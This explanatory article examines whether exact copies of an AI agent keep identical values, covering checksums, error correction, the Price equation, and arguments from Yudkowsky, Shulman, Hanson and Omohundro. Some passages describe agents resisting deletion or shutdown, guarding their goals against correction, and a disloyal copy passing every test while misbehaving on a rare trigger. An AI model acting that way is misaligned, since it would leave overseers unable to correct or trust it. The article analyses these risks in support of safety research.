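# Value stability in copied AI agents: checksums, shared utility functions and selection pressure

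## Copies, checksums, utility functions and selection

Value stability in copied AI agents is the question of whether AI systems that start as exact copies keep the same goals as one another and as the original. A company might run 1,000 copies of one model as agents, meaning programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, and want all of them to have the same values in ten years. Unlike an animal breeder, the company can duplicate the whole system bit for bit and then verify the duplicate. Some writers conclude that evolution by natural selection cannot begin in such a population. Others expect copies with the same goal to act together as a single group, and still others expect selection to return by another route.

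### What the company copies and what it can check

The company copies a file of weights, the numbers (often many billions of them) that determine how a trained model responds. Any two instances that started from the same weights count as copies of each other, even if their histories have since differed. Each running copy builds up learned state, which consists of the text in its context, the notes it has saved to memory files and, in some designs, weights that update while it works. After a month, one copy has processed insurance claims and another has debugged payroll software, so their memory files have little in common, although their original weights files are still identical. Copying the original weights does not copy this learned state unless somebody saves it too.

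Two operations, resets and fine-tuning, change what is running. A reset replaces a running copy with a fresh one started from a saved state, erasing whatever the old copy had learned since that state. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, which changes its weights.

The company verifies each copy of the weights with a checksum, a short number computed from a file. If the file changes, the number almost certainly changes too. The company computes the checksum of the original weights once and compares it with the checksum of every new copy. A mismatch shows that the file has changed, but not where or what the damaged part used to contain. The usual response is to discard the file and fetch another.

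An error-correcting code does more, because it stores redundant data from which a computer can restore what was lost. The mathematician Richard Hamming invented the first one in 1950. A well-known version adds three check bits to every four bits of data. If one of the seven flips, the pattern of failed checks identifies which, and the computer flips it back. If two flip, the same procedure flips the wrong bit. The ability to repair errors hardly matters to the company while it holds one good master file, since it can discard a bad copy and make a new one, but it matters a good deal if the master becomes corrupted.

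Simple checksums also detect accidental changes better than deliberate ones. Someone who can rewrite the file may be able to make the altered version match the stored checksum, or may replace the checksum itself. Cryptographic hash functions make a deliberate match very hard, but the company must still store the reference value securely.

Copy fidelity is the share of copies that are identical to the system they came from. The company can bring the fidelity of its weights files very close to 100% by running a checksum on each copy and discarding any that fail. The checksum can't detect changes in files it doesn't cover, which usually include memory files.

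### What "the same values" could mean

Decision theorists describe an agent's goals with a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms of consistency acts as though maximising the expected value of a utility function. If an AI system kept its utility function in a separate file, a checksum on that file would directly verify that its goals were unchanged.

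Today's language models have no separate, readable utility function. Any goals a model has are spread through the same weights that encode its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so developers have to infer them, mostly from behaviour. The 1947 theorem guarantees that a utility function exists for an agent with consistent preferences, but a language model may not have consistent preferences, and the theorem gives no way of finding the function in the weights. A matching checksum therefore establishes that two models have the same weights, but a further argument is needed to conclude that they have the same values.

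Even a readable utility function could be identical in every copy and still bring the copies into conflict. A shared utility function is one that every copy holds and that scores the state of the world the same way whichever copy applies it, such as "as many of this hospital's patients recover as possible." An agent-relative goal refers to the agent that holds it, such as "that I keep running." If two copies have that goal and share a server that can run only one of them, their goals conflict even though their files have the same checksum.

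Value drift is a change over time in what an agent or a population of agents pursues. A single agent can drift without being copied. If some members of a population multiply faster than others, the population can drift even though no member changes, which is the case the theory of natural selection describes.

### The conditions for natural selection

The usual statement of the conditions for natural selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives two versions of it, from 1970 and 1978. The later version requires variation (individuals differ), inheritance (offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble others) and differences in fitness (different variants leave different numbers of offspring).

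A software variant is a copy that differs from the original in a way its own copies inherit. A system's fitness is how many further copies it gives rise to, relative to other systems. Fitness doesn't measure merit, so a dishonest but popular model has high fitness if popularity gets it copied. Selection pressure is the tendency of inherited traits associated with higher fitness to become more common.

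In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007) tested formulations like Lewontin's against difficult cases, and several of his conclusions apply to the 1,000 copies. Selection can act on changes that someone made deliberately as well as on random variation. He does not treat artificial selection as a separate process, so a company that decides which of its models to duplicate is a source of selection like any other. The speed of reproduction also matters, not just the number of offspring. In one of his examples, every individual splits into two, but type A takes one day to do so and type B takes two. A therefore multiplies by 2 each day and B by only about 1.41, so A takes over even though both types have the same number of offspring per individual.

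In his account, by contrast, shutting down poor performers is culling, which becomes part of evolution by selection only when the survivors reproduce.

He also requires that the trait itself help to cause the difference in reproduction. Suppose the company makes most of its new copies from instances in one data centre, because electricity is cheap there, and those instances happen to share a quirk in their saved memory. The quirk then spreads by accident. A quirk can also spread because it accompanies good performance, which the company does select for. Neither case is selection for the quirk. The quirk still becomes more common, so the arithmetic below counts every association between a trait and copying, causal or not.

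### The Price equation

The Price equation, named after George Price, who published it in the early 1970s, splits the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to changes in copying. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it as groundwork for a model of AI systems that design their own successors. Give each system in the present population a trait value z. Let w be its relative fitness, the number of copies it gives rise to divided by the population average, and let z′ be the average trait value among those copies. Then:

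**change in average z = Cov(w, z) + Mean[ w × (z′ − z) ]**

The derivation starts with the new average, Mean[w × z′], in which a system that leaves twice as many copies counts twice. Subtracting the old average, Mean[z], gives the change in the average. Adding and subtracting Mean[w × z] then splits that change into two terms. The first is Mean[w × z] − Mean[z], which is the covariance of w and z because w averages to one. The second is Mean[w × (z′ − z)]. No step depends on genes, so the result also holds for files.

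The covariance is the selection term. It is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies than average, negative if they leave fewer, and zero if there is no association. The other part is the copying term, which Harris calls the mutation term. It is the average difference between a system and its copies, weighted toward systems that leave more copies. Some presentations omit this term. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Read the Sequences, gives only the covariance and mentions a correction in passing.

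An example with ten copies can illustrate both terms. Let z be 1 for a copy that has acquired some goal the company did not intend, and 0 for any other copy. The average of z is then the share of copies with the unintended goal. Each round, the company makes new copies and retires the old ones.

| Starting ten | What happens in the round | Share before | Share after | Selection term | Copying term |
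|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All original | Any numbers of copies, all exact | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| All original | Two copies each; one of the twenty comes out altered | 0% | 5% | 0 | +0.05 |
| Nine original, one variant | One copy of each original, three of the variant, all exact | 10% | 25% | +0.15 | 0 |
| Nine original, one variant | The same numbers, but one of the variant's three copies reverts to the original | 10% | 16.7% | +0.15 | −0.083 |

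In the round with three exact copies of the variant, the average system leaves 1.2 copies, so the variant's relative fitness is 3 ÷ 1.2 = 2.5. Mean[w × z] is then 2.5 ÷ 10 = 0.25, and subtracting the old average of 0.10 leaves 0.15. The reversion in the last row shows why the copying term must be weighted by fitness. One of the variant's three copies reverts, so the copies fall short of their parent by a third on average. A plain average over the ten parents would put the loss at 0.033 and the new share at 21.7%, but the true share is two in twelve, or 16.7%. The plain average understates the loss because the variant left more copies than the other systems, so a fault in copying it affects the total more.

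The first row shows the case the company hopes for. If all the copies are identical and every new copy is exact, both terms are zero. This holds even if the company duplicates one copy a hundred times and another never, because a trait that does not vary cannot covary with how often a copy is duplicated.

A checksum acts on the copying term. It rejects inexact copies, which keeps z′ equal to z and rules out the accident in the second row. Once a variant exists, however, the checksum does not affect the selection term, because exact copies of a variant are also variants. With the same threefold advantage as in the third row and no copying errors, the variant's share still rises from 25% to 50%, then 75%, then 90%.

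Harris gives the general result, known as Fisher's fundamental theorem. If the trait is fitness and copying is exact, average fitness rises each round by the variance in fitness divided by its mean. (In the third row it rises by 0.36 ÷ 1.2 = 0.3, from 1.2 to 1.5.) Average fitness never falls, and it stops rising only when the whole population is of the most-copied type present at the start. Exact copying therefore prevents new variants from arising but does not stop existing ones from spreading.

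The equation alone is not enough to predict how fast a variant would spread among 1,000 copies. As *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* points out, the equation restates the change over one generation, and the covariance may be different in the next. A projection needs an added assumption, such as that the variant's advantage stays constant. If so, a single variant among 1,000 that leaves 10% more copies than the rest each round becomes the majority after 73 rounds, or about six years at one round a month. Whether real agents would show such a steady advantage is an empirical question.

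A steady average is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Godfrey-Smith gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Robert Brandon, of twelve individuals with a heritable trait that is associated with higher fitness. The trait's average stays the same because offspring tend to fall below their parents by just enough to cancel the gain from selection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Samir Okasha counts such a population as undergoing selection without evolving. A company that kept resetting copies that had drifted could be in the same position. Its measurements would stay flat year after year, but selection would shift the average as soon as the resets stopped.

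Checksums don't change the selection term unless someone acts on the results. For example, the company might check each new copy against the checksum of the original file, not just that of its immediate parent. This would detect any variant that differs in that file, and the company could refuse to run it, reducing its fitness to zero. The test would still miss a variant that differs only in its memory files, and it would pass one that the company had fine-tuned itself and issued with a new reference checksum.

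The three views of the 1,000 copies differ on three questions that the equation does not resolve. The first is whether the checksum covers only the weights or also the learned state, which can come to differ between copies of the same file. The second is whether exact copying lasts for ten years, or whether the systems or their owners at some point find a reason to copy with changes. The third is what people change, since a company that fine-tunes its models and keeps the versions that sell best is both making variants and selecting among them.

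## The case that exact copying stops evolution

Selection cannot act on copies that are all identical. No engineer can guarantee that copies will stay identical forever, so the argument is that engineers can keep copies of software so nearly identical, for so long, that the remaining selection is too weak to matter. Yudkowsky made the evolutionary part of this argument in a 2007 essay, available on Read the Sequences, about corporations and self-copying molecular machines. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) makes the engineering part, about AI.

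### Why replication and competition are not enough

Yudkowsky was replying to Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Metzger expected selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their traits. Yudkowsky argued that this pressure could be close to zero.

Corporations fit Metzger's description because they compete for limited resources, and some spin off new firms while others go bankrupt. But a firm gets much of its character from its senior staff, and a spin-off cannot copy them. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, selection can build up over only about four generations before the earlier gains are lost. Bankruptcy still removes bad firms, but Yudkowsky compares this to stars, where long-burning ones are easier to find than short-lived ones but don't make later stars burn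 longer. DNA copies much more accurately, with about one error per hundred million bases per generation. By his figures, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and DNA is accurate enough to preserve it for that long, so other genes can come to depend on it.

Software copies even more faithfully than DNA, but high-fidelity inheritance is only one of the conditions Yudkowsky lists for strong cumulative selection. The others are replication, substantial variation in characteristics, substantial variation in reproduction, a persistent correlation between the two, frequent births of a significant fraction of the population, and many repetitions of this process. Corporations lack high-fidelity inheritance, and well-designed machines would have it but lack the variation. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) make the same distinction using terms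 from the evolutionary literature. They class replicators that multiply and breed true as only "units of selection", and say that evolution also needs some inexact copying.

Even a useful variant usually dies out through bad luck while it is still rare. Yudkowsky puts the chance that a new mutation takes over a population at roughly twice its advantage, or 6% for a 3% advantage. The earlier projection for the company's 1,000 copies, in which a variant with a 10% advantage became the majority after 73 rounds, did not account for luck. If luck affects which systems the company copies, then by the same rule that variant has only about a 20% chance of taking over.

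### Squeezing the variance

The selection term is a covariance, and a covariance is the product of a correlation and two spreads (SD is the standard deviation):

**Cov(w, z) = correlation(w, z) × SD(w) × SD(z)**

Covariance is the correlation multiplied by the two spreads. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the covariance is tiny if either spread is tiny. In Yudkowsky's example, one quantity runs from 0 to 9 and the other from 50.0001 to 50.0009. They may be perfectly correlated and still have almost no covariance. An engineer who wants to stop selection can therefore shrink the differences in a trait or in reproduction, without changing the correlation between them.

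Yudkowsky borrows the trait from a proposal by the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation whose 2000 guidelines covered machines that carry the instructions for building themselves. The guidelines call for encrypting those instructions so that any copying error will "randomize its blueprint". One flipped bit in unencrypted instructions might alter a single construction step and leave a working machine that passes the change on. If the instructions are encrypted in this way, the same flip scrambles the entire decrypted text, so the machine cannot build anything and the error is not inherited. This depends on the choice of cipher, because in some common modes a flipped bit in the encrypted file flips only one bit of the decrypted file. Assembly errors don't accumulate either, because each machine builds its offspring from a digital copy of the original instructions, not from its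 own body.

Freitas and Merkle describe a checksum that does much the same job. It serves as an activation key, and if a machine's instructions don't match it, the machine halts construction, marks itself for disposal or self-destructs. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay asked why anyone would use encryption when a checksum is quicker. Another guessed that a machine with a broken checking routine may go on working and copying, whereas one with a broken decryption routine can't read its instructions at all. The company has the same choice, and a program that compares checksums before loading a model is a separate step that a fault or a person can remove.

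Molecular machines would have some natural protection against evolving that AI models lack. Freitas and Merkle explain that engineered designs tend to break when someone changes a small part, so most random errors would produce a machine that doesn't work, even without a check. They quote the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who thought that making such a replicator capable of evolution would be "a distinct and challenging goal". A neural network tolerates small changes much better. Developers sometimes add random noise to the weights during training to make the model more robust. Many random changes to a weights file would therefore leave a working variant, so the company depends more on the check than a builder of nanomachines would.

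The differences in reproduction might shrink even without any check. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the possibility that AI systems will be equally good at intermediate tasks whatever their final goals, so that some values would have little tendency to outcompete others. In the company's case, a copy with an unintended goal would process insurance claims as well as the rest, so the company would have no reason to duplicate it more often. Equal ability would not help against a goal that itself leads to more copying, such as a wish to have many copies.

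### Errors outside the protected instructions

Yudkowsky allows one exception, which is that a replicating machine could have a fault that spreads like a prion. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, so it spreads without changing any DNA. Suppose a robot arm fails to place one carbon atom in each new arm it builds, and the missing atom causes the new arm to make the same mistake. The fault is then heritable, even though the encrypted instructions are still perfect.

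He thinks this is too weak to matter, because such a fault would hardly affect reproduction. He imagines a lucky fault that saves a single atom and cuts the time a machine takes to copy itself from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. The faulty machines would gain one extra doubling for every hundred million, so their number would take about 3,200 years of constant copying to double relative to the normal machines.

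The machines would run out of material long before that. If every atom in the visible universe (about 10^80 of them) could become a machine, the descendants of a single ancestor would use them all up in 266 doublings, or about three days at that speed. In that time the faulty machines would gain about two parts in a million on the others. After that, no new machine could appear until an old one died. Yudkowsky argues that limited resources don't produce evolution unless a large fraction of the population repeatedly dies and makes room. He estimates that if self-copying machines consumed the whole Earth, less than one further generation might pass before the Sun died.

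Real designs also need few generations. In *To Evolve or Not to Evolve*, Ellery and Eiben discuss a self-replicating factory for the Moon in which each machine builds two more, so that thirteen generations are enough to produce about two million machines. They propose to use error-correcting codes to prevent the machines from evolving, and to fix the weights of the machines' neural networks so that they cannot learn while working. They acknowledge that the circuits come out slightly different each time, and that tuning them to correct for this would require adjusting the weights, which their proposal forbids.

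The small number of generations protects the company less than it protects a lunar factory. The company's hardware is full from the first day, but it replaces old copies with new ones, so it has the deaths and births that Yudkowsky's machines would lack. Monthly replacement gives 120 generations in ten years. That is far fewer than the 768 that a gene with a 3% advantage needs in Yudkowsky's example, or the thousands needed to evolve a complex organ. But a variant with a 10% advantage could become the majority in that time, so the company has to rely mainly on the lack of variation.

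Another commenter on the essay pointed out that a population doesn't need a complex adaptation to become dangerous. If nanobots copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them, a single mutation that disables the circuit is enough, because selection then favours the nanobots that keep copying. Yudkowsky's list of conditions doesn't rule this out, since it covers only the evolution of complex structures. Encrypting the instructions would protect against it, because an error in the instructions for the circuit would scramble all the others. But encryption wouldn't prevent single-step changes outside the protected instructions. In an AI agent, those would include changes to its memory files, which could affect copying more than a missing carbon atom does in a nanobot.

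### How error correction preserves a file

*AGI and Lock-in* asks whether an institution run by AI could keep to one set of values for millions of years. Its fourth section argues that the institution could at least preserve a full record of them. The record could be an entire AI system that had studied the values and could say how they apply to new cases. It would be far more detailed than any written constitution. Finnveden and colleagues consider this part of their argument solid. They are less certain that a system that must keep learning would never change its values, and error correction does not remove that problem.

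The simplest method is redundancy, in which a computer stores each bit several times and reads off the majority. If errors are independent, the chance that they change the majority falls exponentially with the number of repetitions.

Repetition wastes space, and the noisy-channel theorem shows how much of it a better code could save. The mathematician Claude Shannon proved the theorem in 1948. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the channel has a capacity of

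**C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)**

C is the largest share of the stored bits that can carry the actual data. At any share below C, some codes bring the probability of error arbitrarily close to zero, provided the message is long enough. When p is one in a million, H(p) is about 0.00002, so in principle a very long file needs only about 0.002% extra data. Storing everything three times adds 200% and still leaves some errors. The theorem doesn't provide a way to construct the ideal code, but according to *AGI and Lock-in* the best current codes come close to the limit.

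A running model also has to calculate correctly, and small errors could accumulate over a long computation. Engineers can guard against this by breaking the computation into steps, performing each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. Suppose k repetitions reduce the chance of a wrong step to e^(−ck), where c depends on the hardware. The chance that any of w steps goes wrong is then at most w × e^(−ck). To keep that bound constant as w grows, k only has to grow in proportion to log w, so the total work is proportional to w log w instead of w. Going from a trillion operations to a trillion trillion roughly doubles the number of repetitions. The step that compares the results can fail too, but engineers can arrange the comparisons so that this rarely affects much of the hardware at once.

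These methods deal with small errors that nobody notices. An earthquake or a dropped computer damages many bits at once, but people notice, so the institution can keep copies in many places and replace any it loses. Finnveden and colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or intelligent action could then destroy the record.

Formation Research, a group that studies the risk of permanently entrenched power, accepts this conclusion and finds it alarming. Human dictatorships have changed as one leader succeeded another, but a digital dictator might not change. The group suggests injecting random noise into such a system's weights or forcing it to restart. It admits that the noise would probably make the system worse at its other work, and that a built-in restart would fail if the system could modify its own design.

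### The arithmetic for a large model

The figures here are calculated from assumed values, not measured. A model with 10^12 weights at 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, or two terabytes. Suppose each stored bit has an independent probability p = 10^-6 of being wrong. A majority vote among three copies gives the wrong bit if at least two copies are wrong, and there are three possible pairs, so the probability is about 3p². A vote among five copies fails if at least three are wrong, which can happen in ten ways, so the probability is about 10p³.

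| Times each bit is stored | Chance that a bit reads wrongly | Expected wrong bits in the file | Chance that the whole file is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^-6 | 16 million | effectively zero |
| 3 | 3 × 10^-12 | 48 | about 10^-21 |
| 5 | 10^-17 | 0.00016 | 99.98% |

The last column shows the expected copy fidelity. It rises from almost 0% with three repetitions to almost 100% with five, because a copy is exact only if every bit is right.

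A checksum sometimes has to be combined with error correction. At this error rate, every unprotected copy would fail the check, and the company could keep fetching replacements without ever getting a good one. It would have to correct the errors first, or divide the file into small blocks and check each separately. About 90% of 100,000-bit blocks would arrive intact, and the company could fetch the rest again.

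Once most copies are good, a checksum catches nearly all of the bad ones. A random corruption has a 1 in 2^32 chance (about 2 × 10^-10) of passing a 32-bit checksum and about a 10^-77 chance of passing a 256-bit hash. The company makes 120,000 copies over ten years of monthly replacement. Even if all of them were corrupted, the chance of any passing the 32-bit checksum would be about 1 in 36,000.

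In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, a reader asked how much extra storage would keep a petabyte (500 times the model above) intact for a billion years. Finnveden did a similar calculation in reply, using an error rate for computer memory of about 1.5 × 10^-11 per bit per day and assuming that a vote among the copies resets every bit once a day. A bit stored once has a 0.4% chance of lasting the billion years. With three copies of each bit, about a million errors probably remain in the petabyte. With five, the whole petabyte has about a 99.99% chance of surviving. He then assumed five sites, each with a 0.1% chance of being lost on any day and each replaced within a day, and found a 99.96% chance that at least one is always working. Keeping five copies at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage.

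The reader replied that a civilisation which gave up 96% of its storage to redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. Finnveden agreed that this would be a heavy burden if it applied to all data, but said that protecting a few crucial files would take few resources. Protecting the company's two terabytes this way would take 25 times the storage, or 50 terabytes, which is trivial next to the hardware that runs 1,000 agents.

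Both calculations depend on two assumptions that *AGI and Lock-in* states. The first is that the data are discrete. A stored 0 that has drifted to 0.1 can be reset to 0, but nobody can tell whether an analogue value of 0.1 was always 0.1. Nearly all present AI systems meet this condition. The second assumption, that errors are independent, is harder to meet. If a bug in the copying program makes the same change in all five stored versions, the vote will not correct it. Even if the chance of such a bug were only one in a billion, it would be a far more likely cause of any given wrong bit than three independent errors, which have a probability of 10^-17. Extra repetitions on the same hardware and software soon stop helping, so the company would gain more from using different machines and programs.

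### Accidents and attackers

An attacker chooses which bits to change, so the probabilities for random corruption don't apply. The usual 32-bit checksums follow simple algebra, so an attacker can change the weights at will and then calculate 32 more bits that restore the original checksum. A cryptographic hash prevents this, but an attacker could still replace the reference value that the hash is compared with.

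After such a replacement, the checking program accepts every exact copy of the altered file and rejects the original. Voting can backfire in the same way. If an attacker alters three of five stored versions, the altered version wins every vote and the repair process overwrites the two good ones. The company can sign the file with a secret key, but the protection then depends on who controls that key.

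Supporters of built-in safeguards have long accepted this limit. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, advises against replicators that can survive mutation, but warns that a sophisticated and determined adversary can get around most embedded controls. *AGI and Lock-in* makes the same exception for intelligent action, but argues that an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from interfering. The company has no such power over outsiders, and its own staff have legitimate reasons to replace both the weights and the reference value for each new release.

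## The case that copies with one goal act as one group

Copies with identical files can still have conflicting interests. The company regularly shuts down some of its agents to make room for others, and an agent that cared mainly about its own survival would have a reason to resist. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) argues that competition would favour copies with no such reason. The copies he discusses are whole brain emulations, hypothetical programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do a person's job. He expects an unregulated economy to be dominated by groups of related emulations whose members will give up their own existence for shared aims. He calls such a group a superorganism, a term biologists use for ant colonies.

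### Why copies that accept deletion would produce more

People's productivity varies with fatigue, boredom and distraction. The owner of an emulation could save its state regularly and start every short job from the state in which it worked best. When a copy finishes its job, the owner deletes it and gives the next job to a fresh copy. For a longer job, one copy first learns what the job requires, and the owner saves a new snapshot from which further copies do the parts. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. It also requires deleting enormous numbers of short-lived emulations, and those that care about themselves would rather escape.

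He expects larger gains from experiments. An owner could teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, use the best performers as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. The owner could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Most alterations would leave an emulation impaired or mentally ill, so the experiments are feasible only if the owner can delete the failures. Some methods would work only on copies of the emulation they were tested on, so a group that had already run many experiments would increase its lead.

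Companies already run language models in a similar way. Each conversation usually starts from the same weights, and the instance ends with the conversation. A language model doesn't need sleep, so it probably gains less than a person would from working only at its best, but the advantage of mass experiments applies more directly.

Shulman thinks that different motives could lead an emulation to accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, and on some versions of that view, being replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting an evening. Other emulations might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Even selfishness can lead an emulation to accept it. If emulation A is about to become two copies, B and C, and cares equally about both, A will want them to care equally about each other.

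Copies from one saved state also start with the same loyalties, so an owner can test a few of them exhaustively and apply the results to the rest. Shulman suggests psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the running software. Experience might later change a copy's values, so members of a superorganism would agree to be deleted after a limited time, before their values diverged.

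*AGI and Lock-in* identifies a gap in this kind of testing. A disloyal copy might behave well in every test and misbehave only when it sees something the testers cannot produce, such as the prime factors of a certain very large number. The paper suggests supervising the copy whenever such an input appears and inspecting its internal computations for signs of the plan.

### Selection between groups

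In the market Shulman describes, owners keep making copies until an emulation's wage barely covers the rent on its hardware. Even a small productivity advantage then lets one lineage outbid the others for computers, and self-concerned emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford hardware to run on.

The selection term of the Price equation can show what happens here, because it splits into two parts when a population consists of groups:

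**Cov(w, z) = Cov between groups + average Cov within groups**

Suppose two owners each run a group of 500 copies. Every copy in the first group accepts deletion (z = 1) and no copy in the second does (z = 0). If the first group leaves 1.2 times the average number of copies and the second leaves 0.8 times, the covariance between groups is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, so the share of copies that accept deletion rises from 50% to 60%. The covariance within groups is zero because the members of each group are alike.

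In a mixed group, selection among the members can work against the group. Suppose 50 of the first 500 copies refuse deletion and therefore leave twice as many copies as the others. Their share rises from 10% to 18% in one round. Shulman's replacement scheme prevents this, because the owner makes every new copy from the saved state and a copy that refuses deletion leaves no descendants. The saved state reproduces for the group, as a queen does in an ant colony. Selection between groups can then favour shared values without selection inside each group undermining them.

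Shulman gives the extreme case of a war between two powers, each able to destroy the other completely with a first strike but only by losing 90% of its own population to retaliation. Individuals who cared about their own survival would each face a 90% chance of death. A superorganism could use the spoils to replace its losses, so its members would see the war as no worse than an ordinary day's deletions. Shulman concludes that a country that banned superorganisms might not hold out against one that allowed them.

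The competition that favours shared values could also destroy them. Shulman warns that some alterations might raise productivity but risk causing insanity or changing values. A group that refused them could fall below subsistence, so competition could force all the groups to accept the risk. His scheme for experiments has this weakness too, because copying the best performers also spreads any change in values that accompanies good performance, unless the loyalty tests catch it.

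Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to try to end the competition by forming a singleton, an authority with no rivals. They could enforce treaties with inspection teams that include copies from every side. Resetting the inspectors regularly to a saved state would prevent them from taking military secrets home. He acknowledges that the same methods could support a permanent totalitarian state.

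### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson agrees that coordination can bring huge gains, especially in war, but doubts that it requires shared values. He thinks Shulman pictures values as a small file that takes almost no resources to install in every part of a large system. If values are instead closely tied to the rest of a mind, then parts that adapt to different conditions may develop different values, and detecting and removing the differences could take a lot of resources. Hanson observes that evolution and human organisations have both produced strong loyalty in small groups such as teams and firms, but much less in nations or species.

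This objection only partly applies to the company. The company can copy all the weights for almost nothing, so its agents start with the same values, wherever in the weights those values are stored. The expense that Hanson describes would come later, once the copies had learned different things.

Hanson also argues that relying on brief copies of one central emulation would greatly reduce innovation. Copies that adapt to different jobs may have no easy way to merge what they have learned, and the best all-rounder may be worse at every job than a specialist. If the company keeps resetting its agents to one master state, it loses what one agent has learned about insurance claims and what another has learned about payroll software. It could pass written notes from one agent to another more easily than anyone could merge two brains, but notes that had changed the first agent's values might also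 change the second's.

Hanson's alternative is property rights, contracts and trade. Before it is copied, an emulation could agree on the resources each copy will start with, and that a copy's life will end when it can no longer pay to keep running. Emulations would need property rights anyway to protect them from copies of other emulations, so applying the same rules among their own copies would add little cost. But contracts depend on enforcement, so Shulman's argument is strongest where no court has power, as between hostile states. The two partly agree about smaller groups. Hanson expects all the workers in some occupations to be copies of one highly trained emulation, and thinks this would help them coordinate a little better. The company's 1,000 agents are much closer to this case than to a whole civilisation.

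### What a shared utility function settles

A commenter on Hanson's post pointed out that the content of the shared values matters. Emulations don't form a superorganism if the belief they all share is that the individual comes first. *AGI and Lock-in* raises the same problem with copying human brains. People's goals are partly agent-relative, so each copy might pursue its own happiness and come into conflict with the others.

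Suppose a server yields 10 units of output if copy A uses it and 7 if copy B does, because A has better notes on the job. Only one of them can use it.

| What each copy values | What B believes | A's choice | B's choice | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | A yields 10, B yields 7 | A | A | They already agree |
| Its own running | A yields 10, B yields 7 | A | B | A bargain or an outside decision |
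| Total output | A yields 10, B yields 12 | A | B | A trial run |
| Total output | A yields 10, B yields 7, but A may have a different goal | A | B, if its doubt is strong enough | Evidence about A's goal |

When each copy values its own running, they conflict even though they agree on every fact, so no further information about output will help.

When both copies value total output and B wrongly believes it would produce 12 with the server, they disagree only about a fact. If B is unsure and gives probability p to producing 12 rather than 7, it expects to produce 7 + 5p, which is more than 10 only if p is above 60%. A trial run can correct the mistake, and B has a reason to accept the result because it wants the server to go to whichever copy produces more.

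B might also doubt that A still has the shared goal. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) expects copies to go on protecting themselves because each is surer of its own commitment than of the others'. Suppose B thinks A has changed with probability d, which would make A's output worthless to B. B then expects 10 × (1 − d) if A uses the server, which is less than 7 once d is above 30%. A matching checksum would reduce B's doubt about A's weights, but not about A's memory files. Exact copying therefore makes cooperation easier, but it cannot guarantee that the copies have the same values.

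Copies can also fail to coordinate even when they agree about everything. If two identical agents face two equally urgent jobs, they may reason the same way, both choose the first job and leave the second undone. Numbering the agents or letting them message each other would fix this. A shared utility function also doesn't guarantee that the goal is the one the company intended, and a thousand copies would cooperate just as well on a mistaken goal.

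### Why an agent would protect its goal

Shared goals help only while the copies keep them. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their utility functions from modification, because they would judge any change by their current function. In a later article, he gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. If it has time for 100 games, and a new utility function would make it spend half of them on checkers, the robot compares 100 games of chess with 50 and refuses. It might have been happy with the new function after the change, but it makes the decision beforehand, using the function it already has.

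Omohundro expects such systems to store their data redundantly, in several places and with error detection. The agents would then use the same methods as the company to keep themselves unchanged. This would help the company if they had the intended goal. If they didn't, they would have the same reason to resist the company's attempts to correct it, and a variant would protect its altered goal just as firmly.

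Omohundro allows three exceptions, which he summarises in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk. An agent might have a utility function that refers to itself, for example one that rewards the agent for storing a function with the value zero. It might delete a part of its function that it never expects to use, if storing that part took a lot of resources. Or it might add a desire for revenge and show the change to an opponent, who would then be less likely to attack. He credits the last exception to Shulman.

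*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out the argument mathematically and concludes that the ability to modify oneself is harmless only if an agent foresees the effects of doing so and evaluates the future with its current utility function. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out that model-free agents, which learn what to do without modelling the consequences, don't evaluate future scenarios in this way. It adds that the utility function must also not itself favour modification, and warns that a learned one might.

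Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, question whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal. In one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. If she doesn't press it, she leaves the wall unfinished on the second day, when she no longer wants to paint it. They argue that she never fails to pursue a goal she has at the time. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the paper replied that Marian is irrational on the first day, when she still has the goal and chooses not to take a step it requires.

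Another participant showed that the answer depends on how an agent scores the future. Let s₁, s₂ and so on be the states of the world at successive times, V₀ the agent's present utility function, and V₁, V₂ and so on the functions it will have later. An agent could maximise either of these expected totals:

**E[ V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + … ]** or **E[ V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + … ]**

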